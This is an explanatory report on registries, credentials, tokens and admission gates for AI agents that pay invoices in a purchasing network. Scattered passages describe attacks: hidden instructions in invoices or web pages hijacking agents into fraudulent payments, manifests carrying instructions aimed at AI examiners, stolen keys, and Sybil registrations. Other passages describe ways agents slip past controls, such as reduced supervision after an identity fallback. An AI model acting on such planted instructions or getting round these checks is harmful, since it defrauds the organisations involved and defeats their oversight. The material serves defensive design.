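The easiest way to avoid a registry's evidence requirements is to understate the task. In India, investors who write their own trading programs get direct access from their own internet address, and the National Stock Exchange (NSE) suspected brokers of extending this access to ordinary customers. Tiwari reports in *Street signs* that NSE warned brokers not to classify such customers as "tech-savvy". Each client with direct access must now sign a statement for the broker, confirming that they qualify and giving up the right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by their algorithm's logic. That gives clients a reason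 to be truthful. But a broker that fails to get the statements is fined 5,000 rupees per client, up to 100,000 rupees, so the penalty stops rising after 20 clients.

An agent registry can make it harder for sponsors to understate what their agents can do by assigning tiers based on permissions instead of the sponsors' descriptions. If a hospital describes its agent as a tool for drafting orders but the agent's bank login can send money, the registry should treat it as a payment agent. Examiners could also compare a random sample of agents' payment logs with their registrations. Penalties should grow with the exposure a sponsor concealed and should not be capped at a low amount.

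A sponsor can also split a task among several agents. Suppose the hospital registers four copies of its agent in tier 2, each with its own 50,000-euro cap. Together they can pay 200,000 euros a day, but each still needs to show only a failure rate below 2%. The tolerated loss rises from 1,000 to 4,000 euros a day, and because the copies share any faults, they may all fail on the same day.

Indian traders discussed similar ways around a limit in *A Comprehensive Overview of NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Framework*, a forum thread. One asked about using several connections to get around the limit of ten orders per second, and was told that the limit applies to the whole account. Someone then suggested opening another account, perhaps in a close relative's name. Another trader noticed that the limit restarts with each calendar second, so a program could send ten orders just before the second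 changes and ten more just after.

The registry can fix this by adding up the exposure of all the agents that draw on the same money and setting the tier by the total. The bank can help by applying its cap to the hospital's whole account instead of to each agent. The registry also has to recognise related sponsors, because a hospital group could register agents through several subsidiaries. This is one reason to verify the sponsor's identity even in tier 1.

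Adding up money doesn't catch every split. The hospital might have one agent that adds suppliers to the approved list and another that pays only suppliers on that list. The first agent moves no money, but it can add a fraudster whom the second will then pay. The registry should therefore ask which agents share data or pass work to each other, and place each agent according to what the group can do.

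The third route is to reuse an approval for a riskier task. If the hospital gives its price-checking agent a payment tool, the manifest changes and the hash check detects the change. If the bank raises the payment agent's cap from 50,000 to 200,000 euros, the agent's files stay the same, so the hash check detects nothing. A rule like SEBI's, which requires approval for changes to the algorithm, might not cover this either. The approval should name the task and its limits, and the hospital should have to apply again before raising them. The bank could also agree to refuse a higher cap until the registry confirms the new tier.

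Exposure can grow without anyone intending it. If the hospital takes over a neighbouring clinic and its agent starts paying 80 full-size invoices a day instead of 40, the exposure doubles to 400,000 euros. The agent would then need a failure rate below 0.25%, and supporting that would take about 1,200 trials without a failure. A daily cap at the approved amount would stop the extra payments until the hospital had supplied the evidence or asked a person to approve them.

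## How is a credential issued, and when does it stop being valid?

Once the hospital supplies the evidence for tier 2, the registry can issue a credential for version 3 of the invoice agent. The registry has to tie the credential to something a thief can't copy along with it, and make sure the credential stops working when the facts in it are out of date.

### From key pair to status record

Issuing the credential takes six steps:

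1. Make a key pair. The hospital's server generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. Ideally, a security chip creates and stores the private key so that no software can read it. The registry never needs to see it.
2. Prove possession. The hospital sends the registry the public key, and the registry replies with a nonce. The agent signs the nonce with its private key, and the registry checks the signature. Without this step, someone could register another company's public key as their own.
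3. Check the claims. The registry's examiners verify the hospital's identity, the manifest, the bank's settings and the test results.
4. Set an expiry date.
5. Sign. The registry signs the claims and the date with its own private key.
6. Publish a status record. The registry can't edit a credential after handing it over, so it keeps a separate online entry showing whether the credential is still valid.

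### The hospital's credential

With invented names and shortened hashes, the result might look like this:

```yaml
issuer: purchasing network registry
agent: did:web:hospital.example:invoice-agent
sponsor: Example Hospital
version: 3
manifest_hash: sha256:5d20...
task: pay supplier invoices
limit_per_invoice_eur: 5000
limit_per_day_eur: 50000
evidence_tier: 2
valid_for: purchasing network
valid_from: 2026-12-07
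valid_until: 2027-02-18
status: https://registry.example/status/4711
signature: 9ac4...        # made with the registry's private key
```

The agent's name is a decentralised identifier (DID), which leads to a small public file containing the agent's public key. The manifest requires payment tests less than 90 days old, so the expiry date depends on when the laboratory finished its tests, which in this example was 20 November.

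| Field | What it ties the credential to | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | The registry | The hospital could change 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Agent | The agent's key | A thief could present a copy as their own |
| Sponsor | The hospital | Nobody would answer for a wrong payment |
| Version and manifest hash | The documents that the examiners read | The hospital could use the credential for version 4 |
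| Task, limits and tier | The registry's decision | An agent approved to look up prices could claim permission to pay |
| Valid for | One network | Another network could rely on it for risks nobody had assessed |
| Dates | The age of the evidence | Old test results would count forever |
| Status | The registry's current view | Suppliers would not learn of a revocation |

The key identifies the agent but doesn't prove which version is running, because the hospital could load version 4 and keep using the same key. Only a signed report from the processor can rule that out.

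### A certificate tied to a domain name

Websites identify themselves with X.509 certificates, which tie a public key to a name and carry an issuer's signature and an expiry date. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) extends this system to agents. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names.

Under ANS, the hospital's agent might be called `ans://v3.0.0.invoices.hospital.example`, and it would have two certificates. A public certificate authority issues the first for the domain, and this certificate stays the same when the agent's version changes. A private authority issues the second, the identity certificate, for the full name, including the version number. Public authorities can't issue it because industry rules forbid that type of name in website certificates.

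To register, the hospital submits its domain, the version number, at least one address for the agent and a signed request for the identity certificate. The registration authority then asks the hospital to publish a particular value in the domain's records or on its web server, which only someone who controls the domain can do. Next, the authority obtains the certificates and adds an entry to a transparency log, a record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Finally, the hospital publishes records that help others find the agent and its log entry. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes a production service with the same name format and similar steps.

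Controlling a domain doesn't prove that the hospital owns it. Courtney and colleagues describe a fraudster who registers a domain resembling a supplier's and obtains a valid website certificate for it. ANS offers an optional check of the organisation's legal identity. The sponsor declares the version number, and the authority doesn't inspect the running code to confirm it. ANS could therefore supply the identity part of the hospital's credential, but the registry would have to add the task, the limits and the test results.

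### AgentDID's verifiable credentials

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a more flexible format called a verifiable credential, a signed set of claims about a subject. The issuer decides which claims to include. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this format for agents. The agent's owner creates two key pairs. The agent signs its everyday messages with one, and the other is needed to change the public file behind the DID, for example to replace a lost key. If the owner stores the second key elsewhere, an attacker who takes over the agent can't permanently take over its identity.

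Before signing a credential, the issuer confirms who controls the agent, calls each tool the agent claims to have, and runs a benchmark. To identify the model, the issuer sends a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer can build into a model's text. This works only for watermarked models, and a dishonest agent could pass the prompt to the model it claims to use and return that model's answer.

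The paper's example credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a general test of agents. It also gives separate scores, such as 0.82 for planning and 0.68 for operating-system tasks, and links to the full report. These scores would be of little use to the purchasing network because they don't measure whether the agent pays invoices correctly. But the same format could record 150 payment trials without a failure.

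Xu and colleagues registered agents 100 times on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. Each credential took up 1.23 KB. When two agents met, checking each other's identity and readiness took about 13.5 seconds in total, whether one pair or 50 did so at once.

These figures leave out testing the agent, the most demanding part of issuance, because the prototype's issuer only fills in a template and signs it. In the process Xu and colleagues describe, someone receiving a credential checks its issuer, signature, subject and expiry date, but not whether it has been revoked. The purchasing network would have to add a revocation check.

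### Tokens that last for minutes

A token is a short signed message that software sends with a request. Singla (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, proposes that agents sign their own tokens. Each token lists the agent, the service it is for, the permitted actions, an expiry time and a unique number. It also contains the chain of signed permissions from the sponsor to the agent. A token lasts at most an hour for low-risk actions and five minutes for riskier ones, after which the agent signs a new one.

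| | ANS identity certificate | AgentDID credential | AIP token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | A private certificate authority | Any issuer the relying party trusts | The agent |
| What it shows | Which version the sponsor registered at a domain | Claims such as test scores | What the agent may do now |
| How long it lasts | Seven months in the draft's example | As long as the issuer decides | Up to an hour, or five minutes for riskier actions |
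| How others learn of a revocation | Certificate status services, with a target of under five minutes | Not among the checks described | A lookup for every riskier request |

The hospital could combine these forms. A verifiable credential would record the approval that lasts until February, and the agent would attach a token that expires after five minutes to each payment order.

X.509 certificates and verifiable credentials are adopted standards. ANS and AIP are Internet-Drafts. Like Drake's registry proposal, they have no official standing. A draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The latest version of AIP dates from June 2026 and expires on 12 December, according to Singla's status page. The latest version of ANS, from April, expired on 15 October. A similar proposal, Uzua's *AgentID* (2026), lapsed in September. Cao and Arango Gutierrez's *Agent Identity Protocol*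 (2026) is a separate draft with almost the same name as Singla's. A sponsor whose supplier promises "AIP support" should therefore ask which draft and version the supplier means.

### Why a thief can reuse a bearer token

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. If the invoice agent sends one to a supplier and a thief copies it from the supplier's log files, the copy works as well as the original until the token expires. The bank can't tell the thief from the agent because nothing in the request depends on who sends it.

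*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes several credential thefts. In one 2025 incident, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers, partly by using AI tools already installed there to search for them. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on long-lived keys or access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In the draft, NIST had warned about weaknesses in how systems protect, check and revoke tokens, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

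Proof of possession prevents this kind of reuse. With each request, the agent sends a second message that it has just signed with its private key. In AIP, this message contains the type and address of the request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. A thief who has only the token can't produce the message. If a thief copies both, another service will reject them because the address doesn't match, and the same service will reject them because it has already seen the unique number. Services also reject messages more than about five minutes old. Singla requires proof of possession for all riskier actions but only some low-risk ones, so a thief could still use some stolen tokens for up to an hour.

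Proof of possession doesn't help if the thief also steals the private key, and malware that can read a token from a file can often read a key from another file. Ganesan therefore proposes a separate program that keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. The program takes the service's address from the live connection instead of from the model, so hidden instructions in an invoice can't make it sign in to an attacker's site. Such instructions could still make the agent misuse a service that it has permission to use. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

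### Changes that need fresh approval

Courtney and colleagues require a new version number and a new identity certificate after every change to an agent's software or capabilities. If the certificate is about to expire and the code is unchanged, the sponsor only has to renew it. The rule is easy to apply, but it treats a corrected spelling mistake like a new model. A registry that also relies on tests could ask whether the change might make its evidence out of date:

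| Change | Fresh approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or precision | Yes, with new tests | It may read the same invoice differently |
| New wording in the prompt | Yes, though an examiner may accept fewer tests for a minor correction | One sentence can remove a safeguard |
| New tool or tool version | Yes | It can change what the agent does or reads |
| New sponsor | Yes, but old tests may still count | Someone else now answers for the agent |
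| New task or higher limit | Yes | The agent may belong in a higher tier |
| Lower spending limit | No | The possible loss is smaller |
| New key for the same agent | No, if the sponsor proves it made the change | The agent's behaviour stays the same |
| New contact person | No | The registry can update its own entry |
| Restart, or a move to an identical server | No | The files and settings still match |

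Ownership can change without any change to the software, for example when one company buys another's domain. In ANS, if a different company registers an agent at a domain that already has one, the authority must revoke the earlier registration.

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. AIP's identity record always includes the model's name, but a hash of the model is optional for low-risk agents and only recommended for those in the middle tier. Without the hash, such a change would not affect the registration.

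If approval takes weeks, the hospital has a reason to postpone security fixes. The registry could let a corrected agent start immediately in tier 1, where it drafts payments for a person to sign, while the laboratory tests it for tier 2.

The registry also has to decide what happens to the old version. GoDaddy's *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (2025) describes revoking the old certificate immediately when there is a new version. The later ANS draft leaves both versions active and sets no deadline for retiring the old one. Immediate revocation could stop all payments if the new version fails. But without a deadline, the hospital could keep running an old version that pays invoices twice. An overlap of a few days seems a sensible compromise.

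### Expiry, suspension and revocation

A credential expires on its end date even if nobody has noticed a problem. Before then, the registry can suspend it temporarily or revoke it permanently. If the hospital discovers a double payment, for example, the registry can suspend the credential while staff investigate. If someone steals the agent's key, the registry should revoke the credential.

Neither draft has a full equivalent of suspension. In AIP, an agent is either active or revoked, although its sponsor can withdraw a single permission, such as the right to pay, and grant it again later. ANS has "suppression", which begins when several monitors report that an agent's public records no longer match the log. If the authority confirms the mismatch, search services remove the agent from their listings. A supplier that already has the agent's address could presumably still connect to it.

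Under Singla's rules, only the sponsor or a parent agent can submit a revocation. The registry can act alone only if a parent has lost its registration, the agent has stopped sending signs of life, or a deadline has passed. This protects agents from outsiders who want to shut them down, but a fraudulent sponsor is unlikely to revoke its own agent. The purchasing network's registry should therefore keep the power to revoke any credential it has signed.

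For riskier actions under AIP, the service checks the agent's status with the registry on every request and refuses the request if the registry doesn't respond. A registry outage would therefore stop the hospital's payments. ANS lets agents keep connecting during an outage, so a revoked agent could also keep connecting until its revocation has reached everyone. Refusing is safer for payments, because suppliers can usually wait a few hours for their money.

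### What a stolen key could cost

Suppose a thief copies the agent's private key. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the bank accepts one 5,000-euro payment from the agent every six minutes, or 50,000 euros an hour, and has no daily cap. The registry issues the tokens. The hospital notices the theft after two hours and revokes the key, so the thief can't get any more tokens. But if the network doesn't look up revocations, a token issued just before that moment works until it expires. With $D$ hours until the revocation and a token life of $T$ hours, the loss is about

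$$50{,}000 \times (D + T)$$

The table counts whole payments and includes the theft of a bearer token for comparison.

| What happens | 24-hour token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| The thief has only a bearer token, and nobody notices | 1,200,000 euros | 5,000 euros |
| The thief has the key, and the network doesn't look up revocations | 1,300,000 euros | 105,000 euros |
| The thief has the key, and the network looks up every payment | 100,000 euros | 100,000 euros |

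After the revocation, a 24-hour token leaves up to 1.2 million euros exposed, and a 5-minute token leaves up to 5,000. The first two hours after the theft cost 100,000 euros either way, so the hospital also needs to detect the theft quickly.

In AIP, the agent signs its own tokens, so a thief who has its key can sign them too. The five-minute limit then offers no protection, and the network depends entirely on revocation checks. Replacing the key isn't enough, because tokens signed with the old one stay valid until they expire unless the sponsor revokes them. Singla suggests storing a fallback key separately so the sponsor can use it to recover the agent's identity. If the thief may have that key too, the sponsor has to revoke the identity and register a new one.

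Short tokens also protect much less if the bank doesn't limit the rate of payments. Software could easily make 240 payments in five minutes, and the loss would be as large as the one in the table for a stolen 24-hour token. The bank's daily cap would limit the loss to 50,000 euros for each calendar day the thief is active.

### Agents that learn or remember

An agent that retrains on each day's invoices has new weights, and therefore a new hash, every morning. The simplest solution is for the approved version to keep paying invoices while a copy learns, and for the hospital to submit the copy as a new version every few months.

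If the hospital wants daily updates, the registry could approve the update procedure instead. The approval would cover the training code, the source of the data and a test that the new weights must pass each night. An update that mishandles 2% of invoices would still pass the tier 2 test of 150 invoices about one time in 20. The hospital would also have to keep the test invoices out of the training data. The registry could issue credentials that last only a day, and it should rely mainly on the bank's limits.

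Memory can change an agent's behaviour while the model, prompt and tools stay the same. The hospital's manifest allows the agent to store only its payment history. If the harness accepts only dates, amounts and invoice numbers, this history can grow without new approval. A note such as "this supplier's new bank account is fine" is different, because the agent may treat it as an instruction. For agents that need to write such notes, the registry could approve a snapshot of the memory and require the sponsor to reset the memory to that snapshot regularly.

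AgentDID includes a check in which two agents each compute a hash of their conversation and compare the results. A mismatch would show that one of them had lost or altered part of the conversation. The check wouldn't reveal a false note that one agent had kept from a conversation with someone else, because the other agent has nothing to compare the note with.

### Sub-agents

The invoice agent might start a sub-agent for each supplier and close it a few minutes later. An examiner can't review each of these, so their authority has to come from the agent that created them.

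In AIP, a sub-agent can have only permissions that its parent has, and its limits must be at least as strict as its parent's. By default, a chain can be at most three delegations deep, and sponsors can raise the limit to ten. The registry checks the permissions when the sub-agent registers, and the service checks them again when it receives a token. Sponsors must revoke temporary agents when their task ends, and the registry must revoke them automatically within 15 seconds of a set deadline. If the hospital withdraws its own authorisation, every token that depends on it becomes invalid. A parent that creates a sub-agent's private key must delete its copy, but Singla acknowledges that outsiders can't verify the deletion.

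These rules compare each sub-agent only with its parent, so ten sub-agents could each have the parent's full daily limit. The bank should apply a single cap to their combined payments, as it should for several copies of one agent.

Narrower permissions also don't make a sub-agent competent. The parent may have passed 150 trials, but a sub-agent with a different model or prompt hasn't been tested. Ganesan would require every sub-agent's key to have its own attestation, which shows how well the key is protected but not how well the sub-agent works. The registry could instead approve a few templates, each with a fixed model, prompt and set of tools, and have the laboratory test them. The invoice agent could then start as many sub-agents as it needs from those templates, with credentials that expire when the task ends. If it wrote a new prompt for a sub-agent, that sub-agent would be untested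 and shouldn't be able to make payments.

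## How does a credential control whether an agent may start and take part?

The hospital's credential becomes valid on 7 December, but the agent can't pay anything yet. The registry still has to change the agent's status to active, and some software has to reject every agent without that status. The network can run this check in several places, and it misses different agents in each.

### From submitted to active

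An agent can be in a registry without permission to run. Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a product that gives a company's agents their own identities. An administrator can stop an agent from getting access tokens while its entry and details stay in the directory, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. Investigators can still see what the agent was and who was responsible for it.

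The purchasing network could use five states:

| State | What the agent may do | Who may put it in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Nothing | The sponsor, by filing a manifest |
| Approved | Nothing yet, although it has a credential | The registry's examiners |
| Active | Start, appear in the directory and pay invoices within its limits | The registry, once the sponsor asks and the files match |
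| Suspended | Nothing, but its entry and logs remain | The sponsor, the registry or an automatic alarm |
| Retired | Nothing, permanently | The sponsor or the registry |

Stopping an agent should be easier than starting one, because a mistaken suspension delays a few payments while a mistaken reactivation could send money to a thief. The hospital's duty desk should be able to suspend its agent at any hour. If the cause was a suspicious payment, only the registry should be able to lift the suspension. Other members shouldn't be able to suspend the hospital's agent, since a supplier might use that power against a competitor's agent. They can refuse to deal with the hospital's agent and report it to the registry.

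### Four places for the gate

The launcher, the program that starts an agent on a server, can refuse to start an agent that isn't active. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes registering each version as a fixed snapshot of the agent's definition, its add-on skills and the sealed environment in which it runs, which gives the launcher something definite to compare. Launchers can also give agents their identities. According to *AI Identity*, standards bodies mostly treat agents like other server programs, which receive certificates from the infrastructure that runs them. But anyone can start an agent on a computer without such a launcher. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer.

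A directory lists agents and how members can reach them. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) argues that it should return only agents with a traceable identity, an up-to-date record and authorisation for the relevant field. A directory permitted to list manufacturing agents shouldn't show medical ones just because it can fetch their details. This filtering keeps members from finding an uncredentialed agent through the directory, but the agent can still contact any member whose address it knows.

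The receiving agent can also ask for a credential before it answers. This works only if every member's agent asks. If one supplier skips the check to win more orders, an uncredentialed agent can send its requests through that supplier's agent, and the other members' agents will see only the supplier's credential.

Finally, the tool or service can refuse the request. Microsoft requires an agent to have an access token from Entra before it can open a company file or use a tool server. An agent without a credential could still get past the bank by logging in with an accountant's password. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) makes the similar point that a broker, a program that checks an agent's requests before passing them on, gives no protection against actions that can bypass it.

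For payments, the gate at the bank matters most because the money can't move without the bank. The launcher mainly protects the hospital from its own mistakes, since the network doesn't control the hospital's servers. The bank should also check the agent's status as it accepts each payment, because the registry might suspend the agent between an earlier check and the transfer.

### How SAGA admits an agent

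In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system that combines a central registry, called the Provider, with checks by the agents themselves. Suppose a company that sells surgical gloves wants its billing agent to send invoices to a hospital's agent.

Both companies first register a user, who must be a person. The user chooses a passphrase and an identifier in the form of an email address, creates a signing key pair, and gets a certificate authority to certify the public key. An outside identity service confirms to the Provider that the user is human, which prevents agents from registering other agents. The Provider then stores the certificate and a hash of the passphrase.

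Next, the user registers the agent, giving it a name, such as `accounts@hospital.example:invoice-agent`, and recording its device and network address. The user also creates three sets of keys: a pair for encrypted connections, a long-term pair for access control and a batch of one-time pairs. The private keys stay with the agent. The user signs the agent's details and every public one-time key, and sends them to the Provider.

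The Provider checks that the name and address are unique and that the certificate and signatures are valid. If so, it stores and signs the record, and the agent can show this signature to other agents. The Provider doesn't examine the agent's model, prompt or test results. The purchasing network would have to add those checks before letting the Provider sign.

The user also writes a contact policy, which states who may contact the agent. The hospital's might contain these rules:

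```json
[
  {"agents": "sales@gloves.example:billing-agent", "budget": 15},
  {"agents": "*@gloves.example:*", "budget": 5},
  {"agents": "test@gloves.example:*", "budget": -1}
]
```

If several rules match an agent, the most specific one applies. The billing agent may collect 15 one-time keys, and most other agents from the glove company may collect 5 each, but agents in the company's test account get none. The Provider also refuses any agent that matches no rule.

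When the billing agent has an invoice to send, it goes through these steps:

1. It asks the Provider for permission to contact the hospital's agent.
2. The Provider checks the hospital's policy and the remaining budget. It returns the hospital agent's details with a single one-time key, and reduces the budget by one.
3. The billing agent verifies the hospital's signatures and opens an encrypted connection, in which each agent checks the other's certificate. It then presents the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own record.
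4. The two agents compute a shared secret. The hospital's agent holds the private one-time key $x$, and the billing agent holds its private access key $y$. Their public keys are $g^x$ and $g^y$, where $g$ is a public number and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Each agent combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same result:

$$(g^y)^x = (g^x)^y = g^{xy}$$

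5. The hospital's agent creates an access token and encrypts it with a key derived from the secret. The token contains a nonce, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests and the billing agent's public access key.
6. The billing agent attaches the token to each request. The hospital's agent checks that the token belongs to the sender, hasn't expired and has requests left.

The Provider takes no part in step 6, so it doesn't have to handle every message. With a budget of 15 keys and ten requests per token, the billing agent can make 150 requests before the hospital has to renew the budget. These limits restrict how many messages the hospital's agent receives, but not what they contain.

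### What SAGA protects against

Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the rules, although it may be curious about who contacts whom. They also assume that nobody steals a user's login and that the encryption holds. An attacker may register a malicious agent, take over a legitimate one, copy an agent to another device, share an agent's keys or create many identities. The researchers tried eight attacks:

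| What the attacking agent does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Connects without a valid certificate | The other agent refuses the connection |
| Connects without a one-time key or token | The other agent ends the session |
| Uses an expired or used-up token | The other agent ends the session |
| Presents another agent's signature from the Provider | The signature doesn't match the attacker's details |
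| Uses a token issued to another agent | The token contains the wrong access key |
| Asks to contact an agent whose policy excludes it | The Provider refuses to give it a key |
| Tries to register copies of itself | The identity service requires a person |
| Misbehaves with its own valid token | It succeeds until the token expires or runs out |

The first seven results follow from SAGA's rules, so the tests mainly show that the software applies those rules correctly. In their 2026 conference presentation, Syros and colleagues added formal proofs that the protocol authenticates agents and keeps their messages secret. They also said that SAGA doesn't try to defend against prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in a web page takes over the billing agent, the agent still has a valid token and can send the hospital fraudulent invoices.

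SAGA limits what a copied agent can do but doesn't prevent copying. A copy with the original's keys can act as the original, but only within the same budget and until the hospital blocks that identity. SAGA also seems to protect less well against one person with many agents than Syros and colleagues suggest. They argue that unique registration prevents such Sybil attacks, but the Provider counts keys separately for each pair of agents, so someone who registers ten agents at the glove company could get ten budgets under the hospital's general rule.

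A user can deactivate only their own agents. If the billing agent starts sending false invoices, the hospital can block it but can't remove it from the system, and other hospitals have to discover the problem themselves. This is another reason for the purchasing network's registry to keep the power to revoke any credential.

### What the checks cost

Registering a user took the Provider 194 milliseconds, and registering an agent took 213. These costs arise only once. Each new token requires a round trip to the Provider and about 7 milliseconds of cryptography. For $m$ requests, with $Q$ requests allowed per token, the added time is

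$$c(m) = (\text{round trip} + 7\text{ ms}) \times \left\lceil \frac{m}{Q} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the round trip takes 150 milliseconds, an illustrative figure, 100 requests cost an extra 15.7 seconds with one request per token and 1.57 seconds with ten. But ten requests per token also give a hijacked agent up to ten requests before it has to go back to the Provider.

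Syros and colleagues also timed three tasks with one agent in Asia, another in Europe and the Provider in the western United States. Each token allowed ten requests.

| Task | Model | Time without SAGA | Time SAGA added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.8 s | 0.165 s (0.3%) |
| Prepare an expense report | GPT-4.1 | 28.2 s | 0.165 s (0.6%) |
| Write a blog post | Qwen-2.5 | 364.9 s | 0.165 s (0.05%) |

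The agents completed all three tasks. The models took up nearly all the time, so skipping such checks would save the purchasing network little time.

The 2026 version spreads the Provider's records over several groups of servers, and the researchers estimate that it can support about 270 million agents. That figure appears to be for tokens that last 24 hours. With five-minute tokens, each agent would need new keys 288 times as often, and the same servers could support fewer than a million agents.

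Each group keeps working if fewer than half of its servers crash, but this doesn't help if an attacker controls the Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) analyses that case and proposes four redesigns. The strongest tolerates servers that crash or send false messages, but it is significantly slower. Two others rely on monitoring by servers or audits by agents, which catch most types of attack with little overhead, and the fourth combines these approaches. In the original prototype, the certificate authority was part of the Provider, so an attacker who took over both could presumably have created fake users as well. The purchasing network should have a separate organisation run the certificate authority.

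### MAGIQ and quantum computers

A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private keys behind SAGA's signatures and shared secrets. A NIST draft recommends phasing out methods with this weakness from 2030 and ending their use by 2035. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with SAGA, replaces these methods with ones that should resist quantum computers, many based on hashes.

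MAGIQ counts an agent's messages with a hash chain. For a budget of 100 messages, the agent hashes a secret value 100 times in a row, and its owner signs the final result. With its first message, the agent reveals the value just before the final one, and with each later message it goes back one more step. The receiver can check each value by hashing it once but can't work out the next one. After 100 messages, the agent has no values left to reveal.

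Owners can also limit how long an agent works on a task and how many messages it sends when it coordinates several others. Each message can be traced to its sender, which would help the hospital prove who sent a fraudulent invoice. MAGIQ still depends on a Provider that follows the protocol and stays available.

### Confinement before contact

SAGA controls who can contact an agent, but not what the agent can reach on its own server. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a six-step procedure that also confines the agent before it sees any outside data:

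1. The owner, a verified person, deploys the agent or connects an outside agent through a wrapper that applies the platform's controls.
2. The agent submits its proof of identity, certificates and past test results to registry agents, which are themselves AI agents.
3. The registry agents have the platform test it with adversarial tasks, and the platform issues a certificate for a particular level of capability if it passes.
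4. They add its permissions to a central set of rules, which the system uses to check later tasks.
5. The platform restricts the agent's files and network access, sets up a firewall for messages from other agents, and installs a way to freeze the agent.
6. The platform records the agent's identity, starting reputation and permissions on a blockchain. Other agents can find it only now.

It is sensible to restrict the agent before the registry lists it, because otherwise a fraudster could send it a malicious invoice while it was still unrestricted. But the agent is tested before it is restricted, so it works under different conditions from those in which it passed. The hospital's laboratory should apply the final restrictions before its trials. Letting AI agents examine applicants is also risky, because a manifest could contain hidden instructions for the examiner.

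Unlike SAGA, this procedure has no tested implementation. Ruan, who works for the foundation behind the blockchain in the design, illustrates the procedure with a hypothetical bank settlement timed to the second, and the performance figures are targets, not measurements. A separate paper on a reference implementation was still in preparation in March 2026. Some of the components already exist elsewhere. Ruan cites Parma, Microsoft's system for running software in attested containers, which is in use on its cloud service.

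### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a generally available commercial product, manages agents within a tenant, which is one organisation's directory of users and programs. In its documentation, a "sponsor" is a person or group that is responsible for an agent's purpose, such as the hospital's head of accounts payable, not the hospital itself.

Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent identity. This role is separate from that of the owner, a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and login keys. Owners are optional. Sponsors and owners can both disable the agent, but one passage in the documentation reserves the power to turn it back on for owners, while another lists it among the sponsor's powers. An organisation that wants a strict rule on this would need to test what its own sponsors can do.

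A sponsor may leave the company while the agent keeps running, so Microsoft offers workflows that notify managers and transfer the sponsorship automatically. This keeps a name on the record, though the new sponsor may know little about the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that Entra's sponsor field is only an operational label and argues that a registry should tie the field to a registered legal person. That matters to a supplier that wants its money back, because its claim is against the hospital, not the hospital's head of accounts.

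Administrators can disable one agent or the blueprint from which the company creates several. They can also block all agents in the tenant, but this takes three policies: one for agent identities, one for the user accounts that some agents have, and one for people who sign in to agents. The third is necessary because, as Microsoft explains, some agents work with the identity and permissions of the person using them, so blocking only the agents' own identities would not stop them.

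Some agents from older versions of Microsoft's products have no agent identity and appear in the directory as ordinary programs. Microsoft also warns that if an administrator disables agent identities, some of its products may stop working or fall back to ordinary program identities, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. An agent that falls back this way could keep running with less supervision than before, so the administrator should check whether its activity has stopped.

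### From approval to the first invoice

With gates at the launcher, the directory, the other agents and the bank, the hospital's agent might start work on 7 December as follows:

1. The hospital asks the registry to activate version 3, which is in the approved state. The launcher on the hospital's server compares the files with the approved hashes and reports a match, and the registry changes the agent's status to active.
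2. The launcher confirms the new status, restricts the agent's network access to the services it needs and starts it without any invoices.
3. The agent proves that it holds the private key for its credential, and the registry lists it in the directory.
4. The glove company's billing agent finds the listing and asks to make contact. The registry checks the hospital's contact policy and provides a one-time key.
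5. The two agents check each other's credentials. The hospital's agent issues an access token, and the billing agent sends an invoice for 1,840 euros.
6. The hospital's agent finds the matching purchase order, and the network's fraud-checking agent clears the invoice.
7. The hospital's agent sends the bank a signed payment order with a five-minute token. The bank confirms that the agent is still active, the supplier's account is on the approved list, nobody has already paid this invoice and the amount is within both limits. It then pays.

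If someone had changed the system prompt, the hashes wouldn't have matched at step 1 and the agent wouldn't have started. If a thief had copied the agent's files but not its private key to another computer, the copy would have failed at step 3. A thief who also had the key might have got as far as the bank, where only a suspension or the payment limits could have stopped the transfer.

### If the registry is unreachable

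During an outage, the bank can't find out whether the registry has just suspended the hospital's agent. The bank can let the payment through and risk paying a thief, or refuse it and delay a legitimate supplier's money. The token designs from the previous section differ on whether the payment goes through.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a research prototype of a broker that, at its stricter assurance levels, rejects every request if it can't reach the revocation service. The paper makes a strong security argument for this. If the broker let requests through, an attacker with a stolen certificate could cut the broker's connection to that service and keep using the certificate after it was revoked.

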